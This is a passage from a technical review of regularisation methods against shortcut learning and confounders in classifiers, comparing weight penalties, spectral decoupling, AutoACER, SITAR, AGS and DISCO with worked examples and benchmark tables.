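The oldest regularisers penalise large weights. An L2 penalty (also called ridge or weight decay) is the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty (or lasso) is the sum of their absolute values. L2 favours spreading a prediction over several similar features, because two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while a single weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, and it tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

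Neither penalty helps in the marker example. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, the sign and the marker, each coded as +1 or −1 and given its own weight. If the sign had the larger weight, swapping the two weights would leave the penalty unchanged and reduce the prediction loss, because the marker is usually right when the two disagree. So the marker has the larger weight at every penalty strength, and the classifier's answers match the marker. L1 even removes the wrong feature first, since the sign's weight reaches zero at λ = 0.12 and the marker's at λ = 0.45.

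Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study a more favourable situation in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* They assume that experts already know some of the relevant features. A linear model makes the final prediction from three groups:

- **Known concepts (C)** are features that experts know to affect the label, such as a bird's beak.
- **Unknown concepts (U)** also affect the label, but nobody has listed them. They come from a pretrained network.
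- **Shortcuts (S)** come from the same network, mixed in with the unknown concepts, so nobody can tell the two apart.

The aim is to give S zero weight. In the table, β_US stands for the weights on U and S together, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and ‖·‖₂² is the sum of squares.

| Penalty | Formula |
|---|---|
| L1 | ‖β_US‖₁ |
| L2 | ‖β_US‖₂² |
| EYE (expert yielded estimates) | ‖β_US‖₁ + √(‖β_US‖₁² + ‖β_C‖₂²) |
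| Causal effect | sum of β_i² / (estimated effect of feature i on the label) |

Here, L1 and L2 do not penalise the known concepts, and EYE penalises them less than it does the rest. The causal-effect penalty is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each feature.

In the first experiment, the label was 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, and the researchers built the shortcut, S, in three ways. S was random in the test data. They measured the model's reliance on S by feeding it 100 random values of S and calculating how much the output varied.

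All four penalties worked when S was a combination of C₁ and C₂. This makes sense for L1 and L2, because C₁ and C₂ already provide the same information as S, so any weight on S only adds to the penalty.

When S was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, only the causal-effect penalty worked. L1 put all the weight on S. With every input scaled to unit variance, as in the experiment, the weights on U₁ and U₂ add 1 + 2 = 3 to the L1 penalty, while replacing both with S adds 2.3. L2 divided the weight between S and the unknown concepts. All three penalties failed when S was the label plus random noise.

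The success of the causal-effect penalty is weak evidence that regularisation can handle unlabelled confounders, because Hong and colleagues knew which feature was the shortcut. They set its effect to 0.001 by hand and the effect of every other feature to 1, which made the penalty on the shortcut 1,000 times as strong.

They also replaced the linear model with a small neural network and penalised its first layer. The penalties then stopped working well even when S depended only on the known concepts. One possible reason is that the unpenalised later layers could scale small first-layer weights back up.

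### Can an L2 penalty increase reliance on a shortcut?

Hong and colleagues state as a proposition that an L2 penalty never increases the absolute weight on a shortcut. This is false when the shortcut correlates with a relevant feature. Suppose that the label Y equals U exactly, and that S and U both have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on U and 0 on S. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1, the weights are

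(Σ + 0.1 I)⁻¹ Σ (1, 0)ᵀ = (0.725, 0.225)ᵀ

where Σ is the table of variances and correlations, with 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty has raised the shortcut's weight from 0 to 0.225.

The proof does establish something, but it concerns the eigenvectors of the data, which are the independent directions in which the features vary. Here one direction is the sum of the two features, with variance 1.9, and the other is their difference, with variance 0.1. Ridge multiplies the component of the weights along each direction by variance/(variance + strength):

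- The sum of the two weights falls from 1 to 1.9/2.0 = 0.95.
- The difference between them falls from 1 to 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

Both components along the eigenvectors shrink, as the proof shows, but the proof then treats them as the weights of the individual features without converting them. A sum of 0.95 and a difference of 0.5 correspond to weights of 0.725 and 0.225.

The extra weight on S does little harm on data like the training set, where the mean squared error is 0.015. If S becomes independent of U, the error rises to 0.126, while the model without a penalty still has an error of zero. Strengthening the penalty increases the weight on S at first. That weight peaks at 0.31 when the penalty strength is 0.44, by which point the weight on U has fallen to 0.50.

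Hong and colleagues found the same effect. On the artificial data where S depended on the unknown concepts, L1, L2 and EYE all increased the model's dependence on S. The researchers also varied the correlation between S and U, and the table gives the resulting mean squared error on test data in which S was random.

| Correlation of S and U in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect, set by hand |
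|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L2 was almost perfect when the shortcut was only weakly correlated with the unknown concepts, but at a correlation of 0.41 its error was six times as high as without a penalty. L1 did much better in this experiment than in the first, where it led the model to rely on the shortcut instead of the two unknown concepts, so its behaviour depends on details that a user could not check.

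### Weight penalties on real data

Hong and colleagues then used three existing datasets. In each, they made the shortcut predict the label in the training data and removed or reversed that link in the test data.

- **Colored-MNIST:** this is the digit task from the previous section, with a colour that matched the label in every training image. With a suitable strength, the penalties worked well. Raising the strength from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the AUROC by almost 0.9.
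- **MultiNLI:** the task was to spot contradictions between sentences, again with negation words as the shortcut. Strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on the shortcut but also made the predictions worse.
- **Intensive care:** the model predicted how long patients would stay, from 19 medical variables and ten artificial shortcuts built from the answer. The penalties had difficulty removing these shortcuts, which correlated very closely with the length of stay.

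The good result on Colored-MNIST depended on the unusual advantage of having known concepts from an unconfounded model, a network trained on data with random colours. L1 and L2 did not penalise these features, so a strong penalty made the classifier rely on them again.

The weights also show a loss of real signal. On Colored-MNIST and MultiNLI, every penalty except the hand-set one pushed the weights of the unknown concepts towards zero while leaving some weight on the shortcuts. This hardly mattered on Colored-MNIST, because the known concepts were enough to recognise the digits. They were probably not enough on MultiNLI, which would explain the worse predictions. At very high penalty strengths, the models stopped using the shortcut but could no longer predict the label.

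### Why a method has to guess

More refined methods try to apply the penalty mainly to the confounder, but the marker example shows why they need an assumption to do this. A second hospital might find the sign in 95% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones, and the marker in 80% and 20%. Its data would be the same as the first hospital's, except with the names of the two features swapped. A method that isn't told what the features mean must therefore treat both hospitals alike. If it suppresses the more predictive feature, it removes the marker at the first hospital and the sign at the second.

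What distinguishes these methods is the property by which they recognise a shortcut, and each of them can mistake the true signal for one.

### Spectral decoupling: features that crowd out others

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) start from a weakness of cross-entropy. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong answer. At the start of training, that probability is 50%. Once the network has learned the marker, with its log-odds of 2.94, it falls to 5% on the images where the marker is right. These images then provide a tenth of their original training signal, which leaves little for learning the sign. The researchers call this gradient starvation.

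In one example, two classes of points form interlocking crescents. When a straight line can only just separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learns to rely almost entirely on horizontal position, and its decision boundary runs very close to the data. Weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and longer training did not change this.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. For two classes, the loss for each image is

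log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) m²

where m is the log-odds that the network gives to the correct label. On the crescents, the penalty produced a curved boundary well away from the points. In their mathematical analysis, strengthening one of two coupled features weakens the response to the other under ordinary weight decay, while the new penalty removes the coupling. The analysis assumes two classes and extremely wide networks, whose output is almost linear in their weights.

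A variant of the marker example shows when this works. Suppose the sign is always right and the marker is right in 95% of images. At λ = 0.1, every image's loss is lowest when m = 1.63. In a linear classifier, m is the sum of the two weights when the marker is right, and the sign's weight minus the marker's when the marker is wrong. The sum and the difference can both equal 1.63 only if the marker's weight is zero. Weight decay would leave some weight on the marker.

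In the original example, where the sign is right in only 80% of images, spectral decoupling suppresses the sign instead. The sign's weight is 47% of the marker's without a penalty and falls to 20% at very high penalty strengths. This happens because the two clues agree in 77% of the images, and in those images using the sign as well as the marker makes the output larger, which is penalised. The method therefore relies on the true signal being able to explain the exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature is still reliable in the test data.

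### AutoACER: estimated causal effects

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) deals with a slightly different problem, where the researcher has recorded several attributes but doesn't know which are confounders. Its method, AutoACER, works in two stages.

First, it estimates the causal effect of each attribute on the label, which is how much the probability of the label would change if someone changed only that attribute. A true confounder in the sense used here should have an effect of zero. Then the classifier trains with the penalty

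average of (change in output when attribute a changes − estimated effect of a)²

summed over all the attributes. Calculating this requires a second version of each input with the attribute changed. For tweets, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the text to suggest an author of a different race.

For a simplified linear version with one causal and one spurious attribute, Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as the causal attribute has the larger estimated effect. But a strong correlation can reverse this ranking. In one of their artificial text datasets, a hidden variable affects the label and correlates with a set of spurious words. The table shows the estimates from their preferred estimator.

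| How often the spurious words match the hidden variable | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of the spurious words (true value 0) | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Estimated effect of the causal words (true value 0.29) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The ranking is wrong from 70% upwards. In the ridge example, if we divide a base strength of 0.1 by the last pair of estimates, 0.29 for U and 0.70 for S, the weights become 0.46 and 0.43, so the shortcut counts almost as much as the true signal.

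Even so, AutoACER had a higher average accuracy across the matching and non-matching groups than all the other methods tested on this dataset, at every level of correlation. The theorem can't explain this result at high correlations, because its condition doesn't hold there. On images of digits and on tweets, AutoACER was about as accurate as plain training, but the classifier's output changed less when the researchers altered the spurious attribute.

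The method can suppress the true sign even when its estimates are perfect. In the marker example, the disease causes the sign. Erasing the sign from an X-ray doesn't cure the patient, so the sign's effect on the disease is zero, just like the marker's. If both are among the recorded attributes, the method penalises the classifier for using either. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for data in which the label causes the input. This problem doesn't arise if the label is a radiologist's reading of the image, because erasing the sign would change the reading.

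### SITAR: features that correlate strongly with the label

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) do without recorded attributes in *Shortcut Invariance*. Their method, SITAR, assumes that a shortcut correlates more strongly with the label than the true signal does. It uses a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The setting β controls a pressure on the network that tends to give each number a separate meaning, such as colour or stroke width. Each training step then works as follows:

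1. For each number z_j in the list, calculate v_j, the absolute value of its correlation with the label.
2. Add random noise of size α × v_j to z_j, so that the numbers most closely correlated with the label receive the most noise.
3. Train the classifier to predict the label from the noisy list, and penalise the squared difference between its outputs for the noisy and the clean list.

For a linear classifier with weights w_j, the average penalty in the third step is

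λα² × sum of v_j² w_j²

For other classifiers, Pal and colleagues show that a small amount of noise has a similar effect. The noise penalises the slope of the output along each z_j in proportion to v_j², and adds a term for the output's curvature.

In the marker example, the marker has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and the sign has 0.6, so the penalty on the marker is 0.81/0.36 = 2.25 times as strong. If we count only this penalty and ignore the noise in the prediction loss, the sign gets the larger weight once λα² exceeds 0.33. The classifier then follows the sign, even though the marker was not labelled.

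The same rule does harm if the confounder is the weaker feature. Suppose the marker appears on 70% of the diseased images and 30% of the healthy ones, a correlation of 0.4. Plain training gives the sign the larger weight, and the classifier is 80% accurate on any test set. With SITAR's penalty, the marker gets the larger weight once λα² exceeds 0.61, and accuracy on balanced data drops to 50%.

Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on coloured digits with a quarter of the labels wrong, as in the tests of eX2L, so a classifier using only shape can again reach at most about 75% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the link between colour and label was reversed.

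| Training images in which colour matches the label | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.8% | 66.7% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| SITAR | 69.9% | 70.2% | 71.5% | 70.3% |

In the last column, no training image contradicts the colour, so there is no overlap. SITAR can still succeed because its assumption makes up for the lack of such images. In the first column, where there is nothing to correct, SITAR loses about four points.

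The 70% column suggests that SITAR detects more than a strong correlation. In that column, the colour's correlation with the label is only 0.4, lower than the correct digit class's 0.5. But the colour fits into one number of the list, while the shape is spread over many numbers that each correlate only weakly with the label. This helps SITAR on coloured digits, but it would hurt SITAR on a medical image where one number represents the size of a tumour and the scanner's influence is spread over many others.

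The method also depends on the β-VAE separating the features. With a low β, accuracy on the reversed digits fell to about 10%, and adding the same amount of noise to every number did not help either.

Photographs are harder to separate into such numbers. In tests where the training images contained only the matching pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5% to 58.9% for hair colour on CelebA, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues attribute the weak Waterbirds result to the backgrounds, which are complex and fill much of the picture.

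They then applied SITAR to the features of a pretrained network, using the standard training sets, which include exceptions. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for plain training and 86.7% for Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second time with more weight on the examples the first network got wrong. On CelebA, SITAR and JTT both scored 81.1%. For tumour images from two unseen hospitals, SITAR improved accuracy from 81.6% to 83.3%, but its scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

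### Alignment-Gated Suppression: the strongest contributors

*Regulating Internal Alignment Flows for Robust Learning Under Spurious Correlations* (Dwivedi, Kalagond and colleagues, 2026) presents Alignment-Gated Suppression (AGS), which looks for shortcuts in the last layer of the network. AGS assumes that the features with the most influence on confident predictions are mostly shortcuts.

For an image of class k, the contribution of feature j is

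p_k × W_jk × φ_j

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, φ_j is the value of the feature and W_jk is the weight that connects them. AGS keeps a running average of these contributions for each class. After five epochs, it starts to shrink the weights of the top 20% of features in each class at every training step. With the usual setting, it multiplies these weights by 0.92 and all the others by 0.996. If nothing opposed it, ten steps would reduce a targeted weight to 44% of its original size and any other weight to 96%. Ordinary training continues in between and can rebuild a weight that the classifier needs.

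The table shows some of the results, in per cent. In "conflicting" images, the usual link between label and confounder does not hold. BAR is a set of photographs of actions, such as climbing, in which the test images have unusual surroundings.

| Measure | Plain training | JTT | AGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 94.1 | 93.7 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| CelebA, conflicting images | 52.5 | 77.8 | 94.0 |
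| BAR, average | 60.5 | 68.5 | 76.1 |

These gains are large for a method that adds less than 5% to the training time, but it is unclear whether they come from removing shortcuts. On ImageNet-9, a test with exchanged backgrounds, AGS raised accuracy from 91.1% to 94.3% when the new background came from the same class and from 80.2% to 82.5% when it came from a random class. The gap between the two, which measures reliance on the background, grew from 10.9 to 11.8 points, so the classifier became more accurate overall but no less dependent on the background.

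Dwivedi and colleagues also report that the more "spurious" features make the strongest contributions. But they define a feature's spuriousness by how often AGS shrinks it, and AGS selects features by how strongly they contribute. The correlation would therefore appear even if every selected feature were a true signal.

The clearest case in which AGS would suppress the true sign is a dataset without a confounder. The method always targets a fifth of the features in each class, about 410 in the network used here. If the strongest of these detect the disease, AGS shrinks them. In the marker example, the sign and the marker could both be in the top fifth, and AGS would then shrink them at the same rate. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress reliable features, especially when those features dominate the confident predictions or occur together with the shortcut.

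### Labels used to choose the model

A method can train without confounder labels and still use them afterwards to select a model. Selection is necessary because all these methods have settings, such as λ, α or the number of training epochs, and different settings produce different models. Selecting by average accuracy on confounded validation data would favour the marker-following classifier, which scores higher there, even if a successful penalty had produced a sign-only classifier. Worst-group accuracy would favour the sign-only classifier, but calculating it requires marker labels for the validation images.

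The table shows what the researchers used at each stage.

| Method | Information about the confounder in training | How the researchers chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-effect penalty (Hong and colleagues) | The shortcut's identity, set by hand | They reported results for a range of strengths |
| AutoACER | Recorded attributes and altered inputs | Average validation accuracy; a second comparison used the known confounder |
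| SITAR, trained on images with only matching pairs | None | The validation images also had only matching pairs |
| SITAR, pretrained features | None | Worst-group validation accuracy |
| AGS | None | Worst-group validation accuracy, unless stated otherwise |

The highest worst-group scores on Waterbirds, 87.3% for SITAR and 80.9% for AGS, come from experiments that used confounder labels for selection. Pal and colleagues followed the same selection procedure as the methods they compared SITAR with, so the ranking may still be fair. But the scores don't show what a user could achieve without knowing the confounder.

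The tests in which SITAR had only matching pairs are better evidence for that situation, because the validation images contained no exceptions to guide the choice. The gain was 31 points on CelebA and 7 on Waterbirds. When Kumar and colleagues allowed every method to use the known confounder for selection, the overall pattern of their results stayed similar, so AutoACER's lower sensitivity doesn't seem to depend on this help.

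Labelling the confounder only in a validation set takes much less work than labelling it in all the training data, but the validation set has to contain enough exceptions. In the marker example, 1,000 validation images include only 25 from each rare group. An accuracy of 80% measured on 25 images has a standard error of 8 points. That is precise enough to recognise a classifier that follows the marker, but not to choose between two similar values of λ. Somebody must also have already thought of the marker, because a worst-group score only covers the confounders that define the groups.

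## How close do regularised classifiers come to unconfounded ones?

Kavak and colleagues compare DISCO with seven other methods on six datasets. For five of these, they also trained an unconfounded model, so we can calculate how much of the gap to that model each method closed.

### The six datasets

Two of the datasets are regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class:

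- **dSprites** contains drawings of simple shapes. The label determines a shape's vertical position, and the horizontal position is the confounder.
- **Blob** contains images with two blurred spots. The label determines the brightness of one spot, and in the training images the brightness of the other spot follows the label closely.

The other four are classification tasks:

- **YaleB** contains photographs of faces in three poses. The confounder is the direction of the light, given as two angles. The researchers sorted the light directions into three groups, paired each group with a pose, and kept every image that matched but only 5% of the rest.
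- **FairFace** also contains faces, and the task is to predict the sex that annotators recorded. The confounder is skin tone. Matching images had a 90% chance of entering the training set and the others a 10% chance.
- **Waterbirds** has the usual backgrounds as the confounder, and 90% of the birds appear in front of the matching one.
- **MultiNLI** contains pairs of sentences, with negation words as the confounder.

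In both artificial datasets, Kavak's team added noise between the label and the feature meant to indicate it. Blob's labels run from 0 to 1, and each spot indicates the label with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The two spots therefore predict the label equally well in the training data, so plain training is likely to produce a classifier that uses both.

The noise also limits how well any network can predict the label. The score for the regression tasks is R², the share of the label's variation that the predictions explain. The best straight-line prediction from Blob's true spot alone has an R² of 0.89, and the unconfounded network scored 0.889.

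Within each dataset, every method used the same type of network. The photograph classifiers used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Blob used a smaller convolutional network, and MultiNLI used TinyBERT, a compact language model. The researchers chose each method's settings on unbiased validation data. Balancing MultiNLI would have meant discarding too many sentences, so for that dataset they chose settings by worst-group accuracy and trained no unconfounded model.

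### How much of the gap each method closed

The table gives R² for dSprites and Blob, worst-group accuracy for MultiNLI and balanced accuracy for the other datasets. The test data don't contain the confounding link, except for MultiNLI. The percentages are the shares of the gap closed. One version of DISCO computes its local correlations for a random sample of reference examples, while the factorised version uses every example in the batch. A dash means the method can't handle the dataset's continuous variables or there is no unconfounded model.

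| Method | dSprites | Blob | YaleB | FairFace | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.417 | 0.281 | 0.607 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| DISCO, sampled | 0.688 (80%) | 0.759 (79%) | 0.804 (53%) | 0.860 (73%) | 0.867 (77%) | 0.751 |
| DISCO, factorised | 0.687 (79%) | 0.751 (77%) | 0.770 (44%) | 0.850 (66%) | 0.874 (81%) | 0.760 |
| CIRCE | 0.606 (56%) | 0.748 (77%) | 0.681 (20%) | 0.822 (49%) | 0.894 (92%) | 0.516 |
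| HSCIC, conditional version | 0.568 (44%) | 0.470 (31%) | 0.708 (27%) | 0.748 (3%) | 0.853 (69%) | 0.716 |
| Adversary | 0.467 (15%) | 0.647 (60%) | 0.692 (23%) | 0.846 (64%) | 0.845 (65%) | 0.356 |
| Conditional MMD | – | – | – | 0.824 (50%) | 0.853 (69%) | 0.627 |
| IRM | – | – | – | 0.821 (48%) | 0.858 (72%) | 0.738 |
| Fishr | – | – | – | 0.727 (−11%) | 0.814 (47%) | 0.645 |
| GroupDRO | – | – | – | 0.840 (60%) | 0.865 (76%) | 0.755 |
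| Unconfounded model | 0.757 | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.908 | – |

Depending on the dataset, the best method closed between 53% and 92% of the gap to the unconfounded model. On Waterbirds, CIRCE scored 1.4 points below the unconfounded model, which is close to the variation between training runs. On YaleB, the classifier trained with the best penalty scored 17 points below it.

These figures slightly overstate how well the penalties work, because nobody knows in advance which one will perform best. CIRCE nearly matched the unconfounded model on Waterbirds but closed only 20% of the gap on YaleB. Averaged over the five datasets, the sampled version of DISCO closed 72% of the gap, CIRCE 59%, the adversary 45% and the conditional version of HSCIC 35%. Kavak and colleagues suggest that CIRCE may have done well on Waterbirds because of its larger tuning budget, but the same budget did not help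 it on YaleB.

Some corrections made almost no difference or made results worse. On FairFace, the conditional version of HSCIC improved on plain training by only 0.004, and Fishr scored below plain training. On MultiNLI, the adversary reduced worst-group accuracy from 0.616 to 0.356, little better than guessing among the three possible answers. One likely reason is that the adversary is trained for unconditional independence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same adversary closed 64% of the gap on FairFace, where the link was also strong. Delzer and Bender point out that independent benchmarks have also produced mixed results, with plain training sometimes matching or beating the leading corrections.

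The results for IRM and Fishr are weak evidence of how these methods perform in their intended setting. Both need data from several environments, such as different hospitals. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, aims to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment, and Fishr penalises differences between environments in the variance of the training gradients. Kavak's team had no such environments, so they treated each combination of label and confounder as one. Each environment then contains only one label, so a classifier can't learn to distinguish the labels within it.

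The two versions of DISCO estimate the same quantity, so the difference between their results gives an idea of how much luck and tuning affect them. On YaleB, the difference is 0.034, or nine percentage points of the gap.

While revising the paper, Kavak and colleagues found that their code for the factorised version did not match the mathematics. Correcting the code raised the share of the gap closed from 59% to 79% on dSprites and from 24% to 44% on YaleB, but lowered it from 83% to 77% on Blob. The faulty penalty had beaten plain training on all six datasets, so beating plain training does not show that a penalty works as designed.

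### Other studies with an unconfounded model

Most studies of penalties, including the one on eX2L, don't train an unconfounded model for comparison, but a few others allow a similar calculation. On the UK Biobank brain scans, the best version of Pfeuffer and colleagues' control-variable method closed 82% of the gap in AUROC. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty, given exact masks, recovered practically all the accuracy lost to the grey squares.

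Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on coloured digits without labels for the confounder, colour. The reference is plain training on digits whose colour had no link to the label, and the link was reversed in the test images. When colour matched the label in 90% of the training images, SITAR recovered 95% of the lost accuracy. When it matched in 70%, the loss was much smaller and SITAR recovered 49% of it. Reversing the link in the test images lowers accuracy more than removing it, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

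The near-complete recoveries come from tasks where the signal is easy to learn and easy to separate from the confounder. A grey square in a corner does not overlap the digit, and colour does not affect shape. But the direction of the light on a face changes how the features that indicate its pose look.

### Choosing the strength without unbiased data

A hospital with only confounded scans could not choose λ on unbiased validation data, as Kavak's team did.

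If the hospital has recorded the confounder, it can partly make up for the missing data by applying the weights of Makar and colleagues to its validation images, but this makes the accuracy estimate less precise. In the marker example, 1,000 weighted validation images give about the same precision as 190 unweighted ones, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 1.3 points for 1,000 balanced images. The weighted estimate is precise enough to reject a classifier that follows the marker, but many of the methods in the DISCO comparison differ by less than 2.9 points on Waterbirds.

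### Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

Two classifiers can close the same share of the gap and still behave differently. In the marker example, suppose classifier A follows the sign in a random 70% of images and the marker in the other 30%. Classifier B also follows the sign in 70% of images, but its answers in the rest are unrelated to the sign or the marker.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
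| Accuracy on data like the training set | 84.5% | 71% |
| Accuracy on balanced data | 71% | 71% |
| Accuracy on inverted data | 57.5% | 71% |
| Answers that change when only the marker changes | 30% | 0% |

Regularised classifiers A and B both close 70% of the gap to an unconfounded classifier. A still relies on the confounder, while B has lost part of the true signal. A stronger penalty would help A but might make B worse.

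Even a classifier that matches the unconfounded model's accuracy may give different answers. On Waterbirds, the unconfounded model gets about 9% of balanced images wrong and the CIRCE model about 11%. If they made their mistakes on entirely different images, they would disagree on about 20% of the balanced images.

A more direct way to detect reliance on a confounder is to change only the confounder and see whether the output changes. Veitch and colleagues describe this kind of stress test, in which an analyst alters a part of the input that should not matter, such as the gender of a sentence's subject when the classifier predicts sentiment.

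Changing only the confounder is easy with a word but often hard with an image. To test whether a classifier of brain scans relies on age, we would need to know how the same brain would look if the patient were ten years older. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that independently sampled images alone are not enough to work out such changes. The researchers who photographed moles with and without surgical ink avoided this problem by changing the real object, which isn't possible with a patient's age.

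In dSprites, a computer program draws the images, so it can redraw the same shape in a different place with everything else unchanged. Kavak and colleagues used this in their test with two confounders, where networks judge a shape's size. For the horizontal position, they measured

S = average of |p(original image) − p(same image, new horizontal position)|

where p is the predicted probability that the shape is large. The new positions come from the whole range with equal probability. They calculated the same measure for the vertical position. Since a constant output would score a perfect zero on both, they also changed the size of the shape and checked whether the network's answer followed.

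When both positions were penalised, the network's output hardly changed with either, and it was still correct when the size changed. Penalising only the horizontal position also made the output less sensitive to the vertical one, possibly because the two positions were related among shapes of the same size. An output that varied with the vertical position would then also vary with the horizontal one, so the penalty would discourage it.

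Another test used the regression version of dSprites, where the label determines the vertical position and only the horizontal position is a confounder. It measured how much the predicted number changed when the confounder was changed, as well as a "counterfactual R²" on images whose shapes were redrawn after the label was changed.

| Method | Average change when the confounder changes | Counterfactual R² | R² on balanced data |
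|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO, factorised | 0.058 | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| HSCIC, conditional version | 0.064 | 0.602 | 0.568 |
| CIRCE | 0.064 | 0.594 | 0.606 |
| Adversary | 0.084 | 0.481 | 0.467 |

The first three methods are almost equally insensitive to the confounder. But CIRCE and the conditional version of HSCIC follow changes in the label less well, so they resemble classifier B more than classifier A. They score lower on balanced data mainly because they lose information about the label. The adversary is more sensitive to the confounder than these methods and follows changes in the label less well.

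The remaining sensitivity is considerable, since an average change of 0.058 is more than a quarter of the label's standard deviation in the test set (0.2). But Kavak and colleagues report this test only for corrected networks. The unconfounded network might not score zero either, because a network's output can shift slightly when a shape moves even if the network never learned to use the position. Without the unconfounded network's score, we can't tell how much of the 0.058 comes from confounding.

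### Why a gap remains

YaleB has the largest remaining gap, even though its unconfounded model is 97.6% accurate. With so few errors, that model's predictions can't depend much on the light among faces in the same pose. Unless those errors are concentrated in certain light directions, a classifier could satisfy conditional independence with little loss of accuracy. The difficulty is more likely to be learning such a classifier from the confounded images, possibly because too few of them break the link between pose and light.

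If the three poses were equally common before selection, about 9% of the YaleB training images would be exceptions, close to the 10% in Waterbirds. But the YaleB exceptions are spread over six combinations of pose and light, each with 1.5% of the images, whereas Waterbirds has two rare combinations, each with 5%. A batch of 256 images would contain about four of each rare combination in YaleB and 13 in Waterbirds. Such small numbers make it easier for a network to overfit the penalty.

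The unconfounded model has an advantage here that no penalty can provide. With pose and light independent, each of the six combinations would make up 11% of its training images, about seven times as many as in the confounded set. Part of the gap is therefore due to missing information about, for example, how a frontal face looks when lit from an unusual side.

In dSprites, some combinations of horizontal position and label are practically absent. The label equals the square of the horizontal position plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A shape with a horizontal position of 0 and a label of 1 would require noise of more than six standard deviations. Overlap holds in theory, because the noise can take any value, but no realistic training set would contain such an image.

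**Noisy estimates of dependence.** When the label is continuous, DISCO has to compare images whose labels are similar but not identical. In Blob, a bandwidth of 0.1 lets the labels of the compared images vary about as much as the noise in each spot. The two spots then have a correlation of 0.5 among these images because both follow the label. DISCO would therefore substantially penalise a network that used only the true spot, even though that network ignores the confounder.

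A bandwidth of 0.01 reduces this correlation to about 0.01, but leaves too few images to compare. In a batch of 256, each comparison would use the equivalent of about nine images. With nine images, the squared correlation between two unrelated quantities averages 0.125. A classification task with two equally common classes has 128 images of each class in the same batch, which lowers this average to 0.008.

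These chance correlations can dominate training. A prediction based only on the true spot has a squared error of about 0.01. At λ = 0.1, the weakest setting that Kavak's team tried, a chance value of 0.125 adds 0.0125 to the loss. If the labels keep their original scale, training may then adjust the network's weights more to accidental patterns in each batch than to the labels. Larger batches would help, because they contain more comparable images.

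**A compromise between penalty and prediction.** At any finite λ, the network with the lowest total loss may still rely partly on the confounder. On Blob, this seems to matter less than noise in the dependence estimates. In a simple model, the network predicts the label from a weighted average of the two spots, and the squared correlation among images with the same label stands in for DISCO's penalty. At λ = 0.1, the best average gives the confounding spot only 7% of the weight, which barely reduces accuracy on balanced data, and at higher λ the weight is even smaller. With exact estimates of dependence, DISCO should therefore have come very close to the unconfounded score of 0.889, but it reached only 0.759.

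Enforcing conditional independence may prevent a classifier from matching the unconfounded model's accuracy. On FairFace and Waterbirds, the unconfounded models misclassify about one image in ten, and these mistakes may be more common for one value of the confounder. Suppose that the unconfounded FairFace model is 94% accurate for one skin tone and 87% accurate for the other, whatever the person's sex. Conditional independence requires the same accuracy for both. If the harder images contain less usable information, the classifier can meet this requirement only by getting worse on the easier ones, which lowers its average accuracy from 90.5% to 87%. That 3.5-point loss would account for most of the 4.4-point gap between the best penalty and the unconfounded model. Testing this explanation requires separate accuracies for each skin tone, because balanced accuracy averages over them.

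## Does a penalty do better than rebalancing the data or editing the model?

A researcher who has recorded the confounder can use that record without adding a penalty. The simplest alternative is to rebalance the training data so that rare combinations of label and confounder appear as often as common ones. Another is to train the network normally and then edit it, either by refitting its last layer or by removing what it has learned about the confounder. These alternatives are often easier to use than a penalty, so a penalty needs to outperform them as well as ordinary training.

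### A representation in two halves

Müller and Berens make this comparison on medical images. Their network turns each image into only four numbers. Two of them form the task half, from which a linear classifier predicts the label, and the other two form the confounder half, from which a second linear classifier predicts the confounder. Training minimises

average of the two prediction losses + λ × dependence between the halves

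The confounder thus has its own part of the representation, and the penalty is meant to keep it out of the task half. Müller and Berens tried distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as measures of dependence. They also tested an adversary, which works on an undivided representation. To rebalance the data, they repeatedly sampled images with rare combinations of label and confounder. They ran every method with and without this step.

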